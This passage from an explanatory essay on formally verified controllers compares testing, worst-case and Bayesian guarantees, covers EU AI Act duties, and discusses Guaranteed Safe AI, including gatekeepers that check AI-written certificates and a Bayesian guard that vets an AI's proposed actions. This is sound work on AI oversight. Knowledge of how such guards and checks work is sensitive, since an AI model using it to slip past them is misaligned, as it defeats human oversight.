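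The machine may also differ from the verified design. For instance, a proof may assume that sensors report instantly. If a drone flies at 8 metres per second and its position readings arrive 0.05 seconds late, it is 0.4 metres past the position its controller uses. If the controller looks up its actions in cells one metre wide, it will use the wrong cell about 40% of the time, and the theorem will no longer cover its behaviour.

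If the engineers know about the delay, they can include it in the uncertainty set as an extra position error of up to 0.4 metres. They can also run the checker on the table of actions stored on the drone, which catches mistakes made in copying or converting it. For the software around the table, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as proof that formal verification can make real software meaningfully secure.

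A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer also needs good reason to think that it concerns the product on sale and not some other version, as Ammann notes. A digital fingerprint of the verified file can establish that the product uses the same file, but not that it has the same motors.

### Would testing give better evidence?

A critic may accept all the replies so far and still object that the effort would be better spent on testing. The ramp allows a direct comparison. Of the robot's fifty climbs, 25 ended back at the foot and the other 25 each finished a run, with 23 of those runs reaching the dock. The table shows what can be concluded from the same records, using different methods, about the probability of eventually reaching the dock.

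| Method | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Single estimate | 0.92 |
| Bayesian average, with a uniform prior | 0.89 |
| Test of finished runs, 95% confidence | At least 0.77 |
| Worst case, Clopper–Pearson intervals, 95% confidence | At least 0.64 |
| Worst case, Hoeffding intervals, 95% confidence | At least 0.48 |

Testing gives by far the strongest of the three guarantees. It measures the quantity of interest directly, whereas the interval methods estimate three probabilities separately and assume that every estimate is wrong in the most harmful direction. Tests on the real robot also include its code, its motors and the carpet it runs on, so they can reveal errors that a proof about the model can't. The guarantee from testing holds only if future runs resemble the tested ones, but the same is true of guarantees based on intervals learned from data.

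So for one finished controller doing one task, the critic is right. Verification becomes worthwhile when the engineers have many controllers to choose from or expect to change the one they have. A building with ten junctions and two exits at each has 20 actions to learn about and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies. Testing every policy 299 times, enough to support a success probability of 0.99 if no run fails, would take more than 300,000 runs, even before any correction for choosing among so many policies. Records of the 20 actions can be used to evaluate all the policies, and they remain usable if somebody moves the dock.

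Proofs can also establish bounds on probabilities too small to measure by testing. Suppose an accident requires two independent faults, and engineers test each component about 3,000 times without a failure. They can then say with 90% confidence that both faults have probabilities below 0.001, which puts the probability of an accident below one in a million. Testing the whole system would take about 2.3 million runs without an accident to show this with the same confidence. The reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption of independence. If cold weather causes both faults, the probability of an accident could be close to 0.001, a thousand times the stated limit.

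Wing treats the two kinds of evidence as complementary, and Seshia and colleagues count systematic testing among the uses of formal methods. Engineers can generate test cases from a specification and a model. Passing these tests proves nothing about untested cases, but it raises confidence and produces data for retraining.

### Would averaging over models?

A Bayesian gives each possible model a probability, updates these probabilities as data arrive, and judges a controller by its average result. The 0.89 in the table is such an average, starting from a prior that treats every combination of outcome probabilities for a climb as equally likely.

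Averaging uses the fact that some members of an uncertainty set are much more plausible than others, which a plain set does not record. It can also account for the value of learning, so a Bayesian planner may try an untested ramp that a worst-case planner would avoid, because what it learns could improve later trips. According to Badings and colleagues, solving the full version of this problem is infeasible because the planner must track its beliefs about every unknown parameter. Approximations exist for models with more structure.

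The weak point is the prior. Suppose another engineer has seen similar robots climb similar ramps and adds the equivalent of fifty earlier successful runs to the prior. This engineer would get an average of 0.96 from the same records. Because the specification requires 0.9, the two engineers would choose different routes, and the fifty recorded climbs aren't enough to determine which of them is right. The two averages would converge with more data, but engineers need help most when data are scarce.

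Whether average risk is the right measure also depends on who bears the risk. A company with robots in a thousand unrelated buildings can reasonably look at the average, since good and bad ramps balance out, but a hospital with one robot is exposed only to the risk of its own ramp. If all the company's robots have the same untested wheels, a wrong assumption about the wheels doesn't balance out across buildings, because it makes every robot fail more often.

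Several methods lie between planning for the average and planning for the worst case. One is to find a controller that works in 99% of the probability mass and ignore the rest. Badings and colleagues find this generally less conservative than a purely robust approach, but say that deciding which 1% to ignore can be extremely difficult. Another is to maximise the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case. If five equally plausible models give the ramp success probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the average is 0.90, the worst case is 0.88, and an α of 0.4 gives 0.885. Engineers can also use Bayesian methods to construct a tighter uncertainty set, then plan for the worst model in it.

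### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout each system's life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or in their environment. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

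The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Aircraft and road vehicles have their own legislation, so Article 15 does not bind them directly. A neural-network controller fits the Act's definition of an AI system more clearly than a table computed from a model does.

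A worst-case guarantee would help a provider show resilience to errors in the environment, since the uncertainty set specifies which errors the controller can withstand. It would also help with Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and robustness. Conditions at the edges of the uncertainty set are natural candidates for that description.

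A proof would not be enough to comply. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and doesn't ask for a proof, so a provider could satisfy it by other means. A guarantee about transition probabilities also doesn't cover cyberattacks or most hardware faults. Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. A proof does not replace those tests, but it could supply the threshold. For example, a provider who has proved a probability of 0.90 over a set could test against that figure.

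### Extending the approach to general-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying the same scheme to AI systems far more capable than a warehouse robot. Seshia and Wing are among the co-authors. In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Each of these three parts can be more or less rigorous.

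A general-purpose AI system could write a controller for a power grid together with a certificate, and a small trusted program could check the certificate before the controller goes into service. Nobody would need to verify the AI itself, and the world model would need to cover only the grid. Ammann calls this kind of arrangement a "gatekeeper". Her list of suitable certificates includes the reach-avoid supermartingales described earlier, and she wants the world models to express both probabilities and ranges for unknown probabilities.

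*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) looks for a bound that a guard could compute each time an AI proposes an action. The guard assigns probabilities to many theories about the world, without being told which is true. One result, which doesn't require independent data, uses the fact that if the true theory is on the list, the inverse of that theory's probability never rises on average under Bayesian updating. This makes the inverse a supermartingale, like the certificates above. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore never falls below δ times its starting value.

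A guard can use this to build an uncertainty set containing every theory still above its own threshold. The guard then takes the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts. In the following example, δ is 0.05 and the guard rejects any action with a risk above 0.03.

| Theory | Initial probability | Threshold | Present probability | Predicted risk of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
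| B | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The average risk is about 0.0125, so a guard that used the average would allow the action. The cautious guard rejects it because C is still above its threshold and predicts a risk of 0.5. If further data push C below 0.010, the highest remaining risk is 0.02 and the guard would allow the action. This method combines Bayesian learning with a worst-case decision, and its familiar weakness is that the true theory must be on the list. For an AI that acts in the world at large, the list would have to be enormous, and somebody would have to define harm precisely enough for every theory to predict it.

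Critics doubt that anyone can build world models of this kind. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world will at best concern rough approximations of it, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model. For instance, whether a new molecule is poisonous depends on cell biology that nobody can simulate in full, and a chatbot's effects depend on what its readers do next. Seshia and colleagues had conceded that it may be impossible to list all the variables in the environment of even a single car in city traffic.

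Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and that AI systems could help write the model. This is persuasive for a power grid, where engineers already have good models and agree on what counts as a failure. The argument is much less persuasive for an assistant that answers any question from anyone, because it has no particular specification that would determine which details matter.

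The argument for trust is also harder to make for large models. An inspector can examine the two numbers that make up a ramp's uncertainty set, but nobody can read a world model with millions of components that way, especially if an AI wrote it. Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Part of her programme's work is to develop tools that show human reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

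That programme, Safeguarded AI, is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It has £59 million in funding and runs until the end of 2027. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who has since become its director, now considers a timely international consensus less likely.

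The plans changed in two stages. In November 2025, ARIA dropped a strand of machine-learning research, and £18 million went to a general toolkit for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained that AI was progressing faster than he had expected, and that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The programme then cancelled a planned call for more projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports eight new projects in that area, sharing £22 million. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to continue until their scheduled end.

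ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons for the change, and did not concede that world models can't be built. The change does move the work to areas where they are easiest to build. Seshia and colleagues observe that formal verification had early successes with software such as device drivers, which have a well-defined interface with their surroundings. Much security software has one too. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections that control power grids and water systems. The proof would have to cover every message that could arrive, but it would not need a model of the people who send them.

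Dalrymple himself told *The Guardian* that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive soon enough under present economic pressure, and that the next best course was to control and mitigate the harm. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* relayed his remarks in January 2026.
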